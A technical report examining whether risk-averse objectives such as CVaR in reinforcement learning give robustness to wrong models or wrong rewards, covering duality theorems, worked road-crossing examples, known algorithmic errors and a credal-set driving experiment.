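# Risk-averse objectives and robustness to wrong models and wrong rewards

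## Risk, model error and what a guarantee is

Risk-averse decision-making means choosing actions by a criterion that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. Finance and operations research have used such criteria for decades. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards or costs, has adopted them mainly for settings where avoiding a rare accident matters more than slightly improving the average.

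Many users also hope that a risk-averse objective will protect them against their own mistakes, either a model with the wrong odds or, on some readings, a reward that omits something its designers cared about. This hope comes from a mathematical fact, which is that the most popular risk measure can also be read as a worst case over a set of probability distributions. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents that measure as a common framework for learning policies robust to modelling errors. Whether the hope is justified depends largely on what "robust" means, and people use the word, like "cautious", for several different things.

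### The agent and the shortcut

An agent here is anything that picks a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability distribution over what will happen under each one, called its nominal model $\hat{P}$. It also needs a number for each outcome, either a cost to keep low or a reward to make large. The true model $P^*$ is the distribution that actually governs outcomes once the agent acts, and it may differ from $\hat{P}$.

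The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

Most of the ideas can be shown with a much smaller problem that has a single decision. An agent has to cross town. A detour costs 20 for certain. A shortcut costs 100 if the agent crashes and 0 otherwise. Under the nominal model, the probability of a crash is 1%. The expected cost of the shortcut is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so an agent that minimises expected cost takes it.

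### Conditional value-at-risk

Before the trip, the cost of the shortcut is a random variable, $X$. A risk measure is a rule that summarizes $X$ as a single number, and the expectation is one example. A policy with a good average can still occasionally produce large losses, and *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to motivate conditional value at risk as an alternative.

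Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at risk level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, this includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the expected cost. A smaller α makes the agent more risk-averse.

At α = 0.10, the worst tenth of outcomes on the shortcut contains all the crashes, which make up 1% of trips, and another 9% of trips on which nothing happens. The average cost over that tenth is (1 × 100 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 10. This is ten times the expected cost but still below the detour's cost of 20, so the agent takes the shortcut. It would be indifferent at α = 0.05, where the CVaR reaches 20, and would prefer the detour at any smaller α.

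In general, CVaR is an average of quantiles. If $q_\beta$ is the cost that $X$ stays at or below with probability β, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_\beta \, d\beta .$$

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this form and traces the measure for general loss distributions to Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2002. A common shorthand, which appears for instance in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the (1 − α)-quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous costs but not for the shortcut. There, the 90% quantile is 0 and every trip costs at least 0, so the shorthand gives the plain average, 1, instead of the correct value, 10.

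Optimisers mostly work with a third expression, equivalent to the integral:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the shortcut, the minimum is at η = 0, which gives 0 + 1/0.10 = 10 again. The minimising η is (up to ties) the quantile, also called value-at-risk. Value-at-risk at this level is 0 for the shortcut, and it would still be 0 if the cost of a crash were a million, because it marks where the tail begins, not how bad the tail is.

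CVaR conventions differ in two ways that often cause confusion. The first is which tail is bad. When the random quantity is a return (something to maximise), the bad tail is the lower one, and CVaR is the average of the lowest α fraction, as in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026). The second is the direction of the level. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), as in this report, a level near 1 is risk-neutral and a level near 0 is risk-averse. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* uses the opposite convention, so its 0.90 corresponds to 0.10 here.

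### Known odds and unknown odds

CVaR expresses an attitude to risk, meaning chance whose odds the agent takes as given. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower expected return to avoid risk. Ambiguity means that the odds themselves are unknown, and an agent can dislike ambiguity independently of its attitude to risk.

The classic demonstration is Daniel Ellsberg's pair of urns. In the version described in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019), each urn holds 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A holds fifty of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person chooses which urn to draw a ball from and wins 100 euros if it is black. Most people choose A.

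So far they might simply suspect that B is short of black balls. But most people also choose A when the bet is on red, and no estimate of B's contents makes sense of both choices, since B would have to hold fewer than fifty black balls and fewer than fifty red ones. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such behaviour, deliberate and orderly though it is. Many people, he thought, act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. (A minority consistently picks the unknown urn. Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.)

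Risk aversion cannot explain the preference for A. Someone who thinks the two colours in B are equally likely faces the same lottery from either urn, 100 euros with probability one half. CVaR depends only on the distribution of outcomes, so it is the same for both bets at every risk level. Bäuerle and Rieder's interpretation is that people consider a set of possible distributions for B and judge the bet by the lowest expected value in the set. If B might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 black balls, that value is 0 euros, compared with 50 for A.

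*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) compares risk aversion and ambiguity aversion using boxes of coloured marbles, where the colour of the drawn marble determines the payoff. In one pairing, the left box always pays 0, while the right box has the same average payoff but a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent that subtracts the variance from the mean chooses the left box. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent, because it knows all the odds and the averages are equal. If blue marbles with undisclosed payoffs are then added to the right box, the ambiguity-averse agent chooses the left box, but the risk-averse agent can't apply its rule because it can't compute the right box's variance.

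The agent could instead put probabilities on the secret payoffs, as a Bayesian would recommend. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a uniform prior over −1, 0 and +1 turns the ambiguity into ordinary risk. They add that learning has a similar effect, because the candidate beliefs converge as the agent sees more payoffs, and choosing the worst of them eventually makes no difference. But a prior adopted for want of anything better may be wrong, and a calculation based on it looks exactly like one based on well-known odds.

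### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers in control and machine learning make much the same distinction in different terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains when the model is known, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is true. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited data and adds that more information can, in principle, reduce it but not inherent randomness. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a practical test of whether the agent could avoid the danger if it fully understood the world. An agent can walk around a pit that never moves once it has mapped it, so the uncertainty is only epistemic. If an action sometimes backfires however well the agent understands it, there is aleatoric uncertainty as well.

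On the shortcut, uncertainty about whether today's trip ends in a crash is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether 1% is the right crash probability is epistemic. An ordinary Markov decision process represents only aleatoric uncertainty, because it has a single transition kernel that the agent treats as correct. In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) mainly criticize the standard models for failing to account robustly for epistemic uncertainty, though they think the models capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough.

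The cleanest formal statement of the difference is recent. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish risk-averse from ambiguity-averse Markov decision processes by where the risk measure goes. Write $G$ for the discounted sum of rewards along one run, ρ for the risk measure and π for the policy. The two objectives are

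$$\text{risk-averse: } \max_\pi \; \rho\big(G\big) \text{ under one known kernel } P, \qquad \text{ambiguity-averse: } \max_\pi \; \rho\big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\tilde{P}}[G]\big),$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is a random kernel, with a distribution that represents the agent's doubts about the dynamics. The risk-averse agent worries about bad runs in a world it knows. The ambiguity-averse agent averages over runs within each candidate world, and then worries about the bad worlds.

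In the shortcut example, the risk-averse and ambiguity-averse values can differ widely. With CVaR at α = 0.10, an agent that is sure the crash probability is 1% has a risk-averse value of 10, as before. Its ambiguity-averse value is 1, the expected cost in the only candidate world. Now suppose the agent gives a 90% chance to a crash probability of 0.5% and a 10% chance to one of 5.5%. The average crash probability is still 1%, so the risk-averse value for a single trip stays at 10, but the ambiguity-averse value rises to 5.5, the expected cost in the worst tenth of worlds.

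Bäuerle and Rieder make the same separation, calling the two parts operating risk and model ambiguity. A policy's expected cost depends on an unknown parameter, and they apply a risk measure to that cost with an adjustable strength, which sets how averse the agent is to ambiguity. When the strength is near zero, the agent averages over its prior, as a Bayesian would. As the strength grows without limit, the agent plans for the least favourable parameter.

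### What a certificate contains

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are preferences, and an agent can have either to any degree. A certificate, by contrast, is a claim about performance that can be false. It consists of a specified set of models or rewards, a bound proved to hold for every member of the set, and grounds for believing that the set contains the true model or reward.

For the shortcut, the set might be all crash probabilities from 0 to 5%. A crash costs 100, so the bound is an expected cost of at most 5. The grounds for using this set might be a record of sixty trips along the same road, under the same conditions, without a crash. If the crash probability were above 5%, sixty trips without a crash would happen less than one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the certificate holds with roughly 95% confidence.

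Without the record, the bound still holds for every road in the set, but there is no reason to think this road is in the set. If the agent's builders say only that it drives carefully, or that it allows for errors in its model, they have not specified a set, so there is nothing to prove. A certificate also doesn't require the agent to be risk-averse. An agent that minimises expected cost would take the shortcut, and the bound of 5 would still apply.

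The closest thing to a guarantee in the literature on Markov decision processes is the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent optimises for the worst transition kernel in an uncertainty set. This supplies the set and a bound on performance across it. Benyamine and colleagues write that such models "posit" that the true parameters belong to the set, so membership is an assumption. Support for it has to come from outside the optimisation, most often from data.

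### Wrong odds and wrong values

It remains to say what an agent can be wrong about. Its expected cost is a sum over outcomes ω of probability times cost,

$$\sum_\omega \hat{P}(\omega)\, c(\omega),$$

and either factor can be in error.

An error in the model is a difference between $\hat{P}$ and $P^*$. For example, the agent may assume a 1% chance of a crash when the true probability is higher. If the true probability is above 20%, the shortcut costs more on average than the detour. An error in the reward doesn't affect the probabilities. Instead, the agent maximises a proxy reward, the one its designers wrote down, which differs from the true reward, the value they meant it to pursue. Suppose crashes happen on exactly 1% of trips, but a crash also injures a bystander, whom the cost function omits, and its true cost is 5,000. The true expected cost of the shortcut is then 50. The shortcut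 is worse than the detour on average whenever the true cost of a crash is above 2,000.

The two earlier thought experiments fall on opposite sides of this line. In Ellsberg's urns, the prize is known but the proportions are hidden. The marbles are in transparent boxes, so anyone can see the proportions, but the payoffs are unknown. Formal models can handle both cases. Bäuerle and Rieder let their unknown parameter affect the costs as well as the transitions, and assume in that case that the agent does not observe the costs. Benyamine and colleagues consider only unknown transitions. They note that the optimisation problem is easier with unknown rewards, because the value of a policy is linear in the rewards and non-linear in the transition probabilities. This advantage is computational, and it assumes that someone has already specified a set of rewards that includes the true one.

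A certificate must therefore specify which factor its set ranges over. The certificate above ranges over crash probabilities and assumes a crash costs 100. If the true cost is 5,000, the same sixty clean trips support a bound of 250 on the expected true cost, more than twelve times the cost of the detour.

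## The duality theorem and the inference drawn from it

A certificate consists of a set of models, a bound that holds across the set, and grounds for believing that the true model is in the set. An agent that minimises CVaR automatically gets the first two from a theorem about a whole family of risk measures, but the theorem doesn't supply the third.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure ought to have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For a risk measure ρ applied to costs, monotonicity means that if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) is no higher than ρ(Y). Translation invariance means that a guaranteed extra cost of 5 raises the risk by exactly 5. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two costs taken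 together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties, but some familiar measures don't. If a road has an 8% chance of a crash that costs 100, its value-at-risk at level 0.10 is 0, because 92% of trips have no crash. But an agent that drives two such roads, with independent crashes, has a 15% chance of at least one crash, so the value-at-risk of the total cost is 100. This violates subadditivity, because the two separate risks add up to 0. The mean plus the variance violates positive homogeneity, because doubling all costs quadruples the variance and so more than doubles the risk.

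The theorem, known as the dual representation, connects coherence to worst cases. In the form given by Ang, Sun and Yao, in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, a risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that, for every random cost X,

$$\rho(X) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a continuity condition, and the maximum may become a supremum. Writers on risk measures call $\mathcal{Q}$ the risk envelope. It is an ambiguity set, meaning a set of distributions over which one takes the worst case.

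Half of the theorem is easy to check. The expected cost under any single distribution has all four properties, and taking the maximum over several distributions preserves them. Subadditivity holds because an adversary who must pick one distribution for X + Y can't produce a higher total expected cost than one who can pick separate distributions for X and Y.

The other half starts from the risk measure and constructs the set, which contains every distribution Q whose expected cost is at most ρ(X) for every X. A separation argument from convex analysis then shows that, for each X, the expected cost under some Q in the set equals ρ(X). Ang and colleagues give this formula for the set, or envelope, and note that the envelope is unique. So anyone who chooses a risk measure also chooses the set, even if they did not mean to make a claim about which models are plausible.

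### The set behind CVaR

For CVaR at level α, the set consists of every distribution Q that satisfies

$$Q(\omega) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat{P}(\omega) \quad \text{for every outcome } \omega .$$

The density ratio of Q to the nominal model, which is how many times more likely Q makes an outcome, never exceeds 1/α. To raise the expected cost as much as possible within this limit, an adversary multiplies the probability of the highest-cost outcome by 1/α, does the same for the next highest, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the worst fraction α of the nominal distribution, scaled up to a whole distribution, and its average cost is the CVaR.

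At α = 0.10, the adversary may multiply probabilities on the shortcut by up to ten. He raises the crash probability from 1% to 10%, which lowers the probability of a safe trip from 99% to 90%. The expected cost is then 0.10 × 100 = 10, which equals the average cost over the worst tenth of trips. At α = 0.05, he can raise the crash probability to 20% and the expected cost to 20, where the agent is indifferent between the shortcut and the detour. At α = 0.01, he can make a crash certain, so lowering α further has no effect. The cost of a crash is always 100 because the adversary controls only the probabilities.

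Other coherent measures have other sets. The entropic value-at-risk limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the nominal model, which is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio. The adversary can therefore raise the density ratio of a rare outcome above the CVaR limit, as long as this average stays within its limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the dual forms of both measures. The table applies four measures to the shortcut, with the level set to 0.10 for those that have one.

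| Risk measure | Distributions in the set | Highest crash probability | Risk of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | the nominal model only | 1% | 1 |
| CVaR | density ratio at most 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | divergence at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | about 64% | about 64 |
| Maximum cost | anything that keeps impossible outcomes impossible | 100% | 100 |

With the same nominal model and level, an agent using CVaR takes the shortcut, while one using entropic value-at-risk takes the detour.

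### One worst case per step, or one per run

In a Markov decision process, an outcome is a whole trajectory, the sequence of states that the agent passes through. There are two common ways to apply CVaR to trajectories. The static way applies it once, to the total cost of the trajectory. The nested way works backwards from the last step. In each state, it takes the CVaR of the next step's cost plus the value already computed for the following state.

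In 2012, Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that the nested version is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process. The uncertainty set there contains every transition kernel that satisfies

$$p(s' \mid s,a) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, p_0(s' \mid s,a)$$

at each state and action, where $p_0$ is the nominal kernel. By "equivalent" Osogami means that the two problems have the same optimal action in every state. The result extends to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, and to random step costs whose own distributions may be off by a similar factor. For an agent that minimises an expected exponential of its cost, there is a matching problem in which the adversary can choose any kernel that keeps impossible transitions impossible, but pays a penalty proportional to its divergence from the nominal one.

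The risk-sensitive agent acts like an agent that plans for the worst kernel in a particular set, but it still assumes its model is exactly known, as Osogami notes. The equivalence is only in behaviour and does not show whether the model is correct.

Under nested CVaR, the adversary can make bad outcomes more likely at every step. Suppose the agent drives the shortcut on two days, with α = 0.01. The adversary can make the crash certain on both days, so the nested value is 200. If the agent instead learns how both trips went only at the end, there is a single step, and the nested value is the CVaR of the total cost, which is 101. The total cost has the same distribution in both cases. Grand-Clément mentions this as one of the main drawbacks of nesting, because the value can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on their size.

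Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, took up the static version. In their setting, an adversary multiplies the transition probability at step t by a factor $\delta_t(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, and a single budget covers the whole trajectory:

$$\delta_1(x_1 \mid x_0)\,\delta_2(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots\delta_T(x_T \mid x_{T-1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Their Proposition 1 equates the CVaR of the total cost with the highest expected cost that such an adversary can reach. On the two-day trip at α = 0.01, the budget is 100. The adversary can use all of it to make a crash on the first day certain, which leaves the chance of a crash on the second day at 1%. The expected cost is then 100 + 1 = 101, which is the CVaR.

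### Two coin flips

Chow and colleagues describe the perturbed process as a Markov chain, meaning that each step's probabilities depend only on the current state, but a small example shows that it isn't always one. If it were, the worst case would differ from the nominal model only in its transition probabilities.

A chain flips a fair coin, passes through a middle state that keeps no record of the result, and flips a second fair coin. The cost is the number of heads. Two heads have a probability of 1/4, exactly one head has a probability of 1/2, and no heads has a probability of 1/4. At α = 3/4, the worst three quarters of outcomes are all those with at least one head, so

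$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{3/4} = \frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac34} = \frac43 .$$

The adversary can now change the transition probabilities, subject to the budget of 4/3. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Because the middle state is the same after heads and after tails, $q$ can't depend on the first flip. Lowering either probability below 1/2 only wastes budget. The tightest constraint comes from the trajectory with two heads, where the factors multiply to $2p \times 2q$, so $pq$ can be at most 1/3. The expected number of heads, $p + q$, is then largest when the adversary leaves one coin fair and raises the other to 2/3. This gives 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, which is less than 4/3.

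To reach 4/3, the adversary has to give probability 1/3 to each of the three trajectories that contain a head. The first coin then lands heads with probability 2/3. The second coin is fair if the first landed heads, and always lands heads if the first landed tails. No Markov chain on these states can produce this distribution, because the second flip depends on the first and the state between them doesn't record how the first coin landed.

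The proof in Chow and colleagues' appendix replaces the product of one-step factors with an arbitrary density over trajectories. Such products are only some of the possible densities, so in general the argument shows only that the memoryless adversary can't exceed CVaR. Grand-Clément states the equality correctly, letting the transition probabilities depend on the whole history. Chow and colleagues' version also holds if the state records the full history.

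Allowing the adversary memory does no harm if one only wants an upper bound, because a bound that covers adversaries with memory also covers those without it. But the worst case may then be a process that the designers would never have considered as a candidate model, and a CVaR-minimising agent may give up some average performance to prepare for it.

### Computing the policy

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for minimising static CVaR. Ordinary dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the end, fails here because whether a run ends up in the worst tenth depends partly on costs the agent has already incurred. Their algorithm uses a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by a factor ξ, the agent evaluates what follows at risk level αξ instead of α. The algorithm therefore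 treats the current risk level as part of the state.

For a fixed policy, this gives the right value. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can fail when the algorithm also has to choose the policy. This contradicts the optimality claims in Chow and colleagues' paper and in several later ones.

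Their counterexample has one decision. The agent maximises the CVaR of its reward at α = 0.5, which is its average reward over the worst half of runs. It starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it receives 10 whatever it does. In the second, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If its policy is to gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that yield −50 and another 30% that yield 10, so the CVaR is −14. If its policy is to refuse, every run in the worst half yields 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4.

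The discrepancy comes from the order of moves. In the dual form of CVaR, the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary responds. The algorithm lets the agent's action depend on the risk level, which encodes the adversary's choice, so in effect the agent moves second. When the adversary puts most of the weight on the state with the gamble, the risk level there is close to 1, and the agent prefers the gamble because its average is 40. When the adversary puts little weight on that state, the risk level is low and the agent prefers the certain 0. The adversary's best reply to an agent that adjusts in this way is a weight of 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real policy can't adjust like this because there is no actual adversary whose choice it could depend on.

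This error is unsafe because someone who trusted the output would believe the worst-case expected reward was at least 4, when no policy guarantees more than 0. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. Hau and colleagues found the same approach in several places, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. They also showed that a similar decomposition for entropic value-at-risk gives wrong values even when the policy is fixed.

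The duality theorem is unaffected, since it applies to one policy at a time. Algorithms that track the reward accumulated so far are also unaffected, because they use the formula with the threshold η, without an adversary. But a user who wants to rely on the theorem first has to check that the algorithm optimises CVaR.

### From the theorem to a claim of robustness

Chow and colleagues conclude from their proposition that "by minimizing CVaR, the decision maker also guarantees robustness". They add that risk sensitivity and robustness to model perturbations are equivalent, provided the perturbations stay within the budget. Ten years later, *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* states as a general fact that "optimizing a CVaR objective introduces robustness to model misspecification". It attributes this directly to the dual form, in which an adversary distorts the distribution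 of trajectories, and it also tests the resulting method in simulation.

As an argument that a policy will do acceptably in the real world, the inference needs four premises:

1. The CVaR of the policy's cost is the worst expected cost over a set of distributions.
2. A worst-case bound holds for every member of the set.
3. The true model is a member of the set.
4. The costs assigned to the outcomes are correct.

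Together these premises imply that the policy's true expected cost is no higher than its CVaR. The duality theorem supplies the first premise, and the second follows from the definition of "worst case". The theorem doesn't establish that the true model belongs to the set over which the worst case is taken, or that the costs are correct, because it involves only the nominal model, the risk level and the costs as given.

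One can see this by holding all of those fixed and changing the world. On the shortcut at α = 0.10, CVaR is 10. If the true crash probability is 30%, CVaR is still 10 and the theorem still holds, but the expected cost is 30. If the probability really is 1% but a crash also does harm that the cost function omits, CVaR is still 10, no matter how large that harm is.

The gap is easy to miss because robust optimisation also uses the phrase "worst case over a set", but for a procedure that runs in the other direction. In that procedure, which Ang and colleagues start from, a decision-maker doesn't know the distribution but has some statistics about it. They take the set of distributions compatible with those statistics and minimise the worst expected loss over the set. The result is a coherent risk measure, and the statistics give a reason to think the true distribution is in the set. A CVaR user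 picks the risk measure first and calculates the set from it, which gives the same equation but doesn't start from evidence about the true distribution.

### The bound that does hold

There is still a correct result here, as long as one states its condition. Suppose the costs are right and the true model makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the nominal model does:

$$P^*(\omega) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat{P}(\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega .$$

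Then the true expected cost is at most the CVaR that the agent computed with its nominal model. To prove it, take any threshold η. The cost X never exceeds η + max(X − η, 0), so

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[X] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\max(X-\eta,0)\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[\max(X-\eta,0)\big].$$

The second step holds because max(X − η, 0) is never negative and each true probability is at most 1/α times the nominal one. The inequality holds for every η, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side, and that minimum is the nominal CVaR.

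The duality theorem shows that the bound is tight, because some distribution with a density ratio of at most 1/α reaches it. No stronger bound can be proved from that limit on the density ratio alone. The proof of the bound itself doesn't use the theorem.

For the shortcut at α = 0.10, the expected cost is at most 10 if the true crash probability is at most 10%. This bounds the policy's own cost but doesn't show that the policy is the best one under the true model. At α = 0.04, the shortcut's CVaR is 25, so the agent takes the detour, which has a cost of 20. If the true crash probability is 1%, the bound holds, but the detour's cost is 19 higher than the shortcut's expected cost.

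The bound also limits only the true *average* cost. Chow and colleagues recommend CVaR for problems with both variable costs and an uncertain model, but the same factor of 1/α has to cover both. The same argument shows that if the true probabilities are at most k times the nominal ones, with k no greater than 1/α, then the nominal CVaR at level α bounds the true CVaR at level kα. The agent therefore gets full protection against bad luck when the model is correct (k = 1), and less as k grows, until at k = 1/α the bound covers only the average cost.

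For example, suppose the true crash probability is 5%, so k = 5. The nominal CVaR at α = 0.10 is 10, which equals the true CVaR at level 0.5. The true CVaR at level 0.10, which the agent thought it was controlling, is 50. To get protection at level 0.10 under a model that may be off by a factor of five, the agent has to plan with α = 0.02.

The true model's membership in the set is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. Suppose the nominal model gives fog a probability of 0.1%, and the road is in fact foggy half the time, but fog doesn't affect how often the agent crashes. The density ratio for foggy, safe trips is about 500, so the true model is far outside the set, yet the expected cost is still 1. Comparing distributions of cost instead of distributions of outcomes repairs the argument in this case, since safe trips cost 0 with or without fog. Even that weaker condition isn't necessary,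 because a true model that makes some low-cost outcome hundreds of times more likely will violate it while lowering the expected cost.

So a policy can do well under a wrong model without the theorem being the reason. Chow and colleagues' experiment may be an example. They planned routes for a simulated vehicle on a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. To imitate errors in the map, they then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half, and ran the unchanged policies 400 times over 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times. The policy with α = 0.11 failed 5 times, and the cost of its successful runs was about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

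That is a large improvement, but the altered maps don't satisfy the condition on trajectories. Hitting an obstacle ends the run, so when an obstacle moves into a cell that the nominal map shows as free, some runs end where the nominal model gives them zero probability of ending, which no finite density ratio allows. The condition might still hold between the distributions of cost if the nominal model already predicted collisions at least a ninth as often as they occurred, but Chow and colleagues don't report this comparison. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that a route with enough room for a random slip also has room for an obstacle that is one cell out of place.

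## The ambiguity set is centred on the agent's own model

The argument that CVaR gives robustness holds only if the true model is in CVaR's ambiguity set. That set contains only reweightings of the nominal model P̂. Every distribution Q in it satisfies Q(ω) ≤ P̂(ω)/α, so an outcome with zero probability under P̂ also has zero probability under every Q, at every risk level α. In technical terms, every Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P̂.

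### An estimate of zero

Suppose the agent estimates the crash probability on the shortcut from sixty earlier trips, none of which ended in a crash. The usual estimate, crashes divided by trips, is 0, and it stays 0 whatever factor the adversary multiplies it by. The CVaR of the shortcut is therefore 0 at every α, so the agent takes the shortcut no matter how risk-averse it is.

If the true crash probability is 1%, sixty trips in a row pass without a crash about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.547), so a record like this would not be unusual. The same record supported the earlier certificate, with crash probabilities of up to 5% and an expected cost of up to 5. The data are therefore consistent with a danger that doesn't show up in the CVaR at any level.

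Even extreme risk aversion does not solve this. Chow and colleagues write that CVaR tends to the maximum cost as α goes to 0, but this limit is the essential supremum, the highest cost when outcomes of probability zero are ignored. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) defines both kinds of worst case, one over every listed outcome and the other over only the outcomes that can happen under a reference distribution. If the estimated crash probability is 0, the shortcut's worst-case cost is 100 under the first definition and 0 under the second, and CVaR converges to the second.

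*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field that optimises against the worst distribution in a set, uses "suppress" for an adversary lowering an outcome's positive probability to zero, and "pop" for raising a zero probability above zero. The CVaR adversary can suppress an outcome but can never pop one. For example, with a nominal crash probability of 1% and α = 0.01, the adversary eliminates safe trips altogether.

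Transition probabilities can also be zero by design. If engineers build a simulator in which bridges don't collapse, no bridge collapses in the worst case either, because the adversary in Chow and colleagues' result only multiplies the simulator's transition probabilities and so can't add a transition the simulator lacks.

### A driving task with unrecorded crashes

The most direct test of this problem is a simulated driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026). A car moves on a grid with 64 free cells, six of which are hazards that block the direct road. Entering a hazard cell causes a crash with probability 0.1. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive.

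The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.271). Its expected reward is 20.4. A detour of 26 steps avoids the hazards and always earns 14. An agent that knew the true probabilities and cared only about the average reward would take the direct route. An agent that maximised the CVaR of its reward at level 0.10 would take the detour, because the worst tenth of drives on the direct route would all be crashes, and a drive that ends in a crash earns at most −8.

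Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that don't know the crash probabilities and plan from a fixed dataset. The dataset has 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell, all without a crash, and k observations of each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. Two of the agents use a point estimate of each cell's crash probability, which is crashes divided by observations. The third uses a credal set, which here is the range of crash probabilities that the counts leave plausible. For a cell with no recorded crash, the range runs from 0 to 0.85 after one observation, to 0.21 after eight and to 0.09 after twenty.

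| Agent | What it plans with | What it optimises | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | point estimates | expected reward | drives through the hazard, crashing in about 27% of drives |
| Risk-averse | point estimates | CVaR at level 0.10 | drives through the hazard while it has too few observations, later takes the detour |
| Risk-averse, credal | credal sets | CVaR at level 0.10, in the worst case over the sets | takes the detour at every k and never crashes |

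These results come from 150 random datasets for each k, with 1,000 drives per planned route.

The second agent exactly optimises CVaR, the objective that is supposed to provide robustness, but it fails because its estimated crash probabilities are zero. If no hazard cell on the direct route has a recorded crash, the route earns 32 for certain under the estimated model. The CVaR of a certain reward is that reward, so at every risk level the agent compares 32 with 14, just as the risk-neutral agent does. The ambiguity set behind CVaR then contains only the estimated distribution, which is wrong.

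The problem goes away with enough data, because the chance that three given hazard cells all have clean records falls from 73% at k = 1 to 8% at k = 8 and about 0.2% at k = 20.

It lasted much longer on a larger map, where Löhr and colleagues put a belt of 329 hazard cells across a pass. The belt is twelve rows deep and each cell has a crash probability of 0.012, so about 13.5% of drives on the direct route end in a crash. The risk-averse agent with point estimates drove straight through at every k up to 67, did so for 73% of the datasets at k = 90, and became safe only from k = 167. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation on.

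Part of the reason is probably selection. At k = 67, each hazard cell still has a 45% chance of a clean record. A planner that can steer around individual cells will look for a path made of clean ones, so in effect it searches for the places where its estimates are too low.

The second and third agents have the same risk level and differ only in whether they plan with a credal set, so comparing them isolates its effect. CVaR is still useful, because with enough data the credal sets shrink to the true probabilities, and the CVaR objective is then what keeps the agent off a route with a better average but a 27% chance of a crash.

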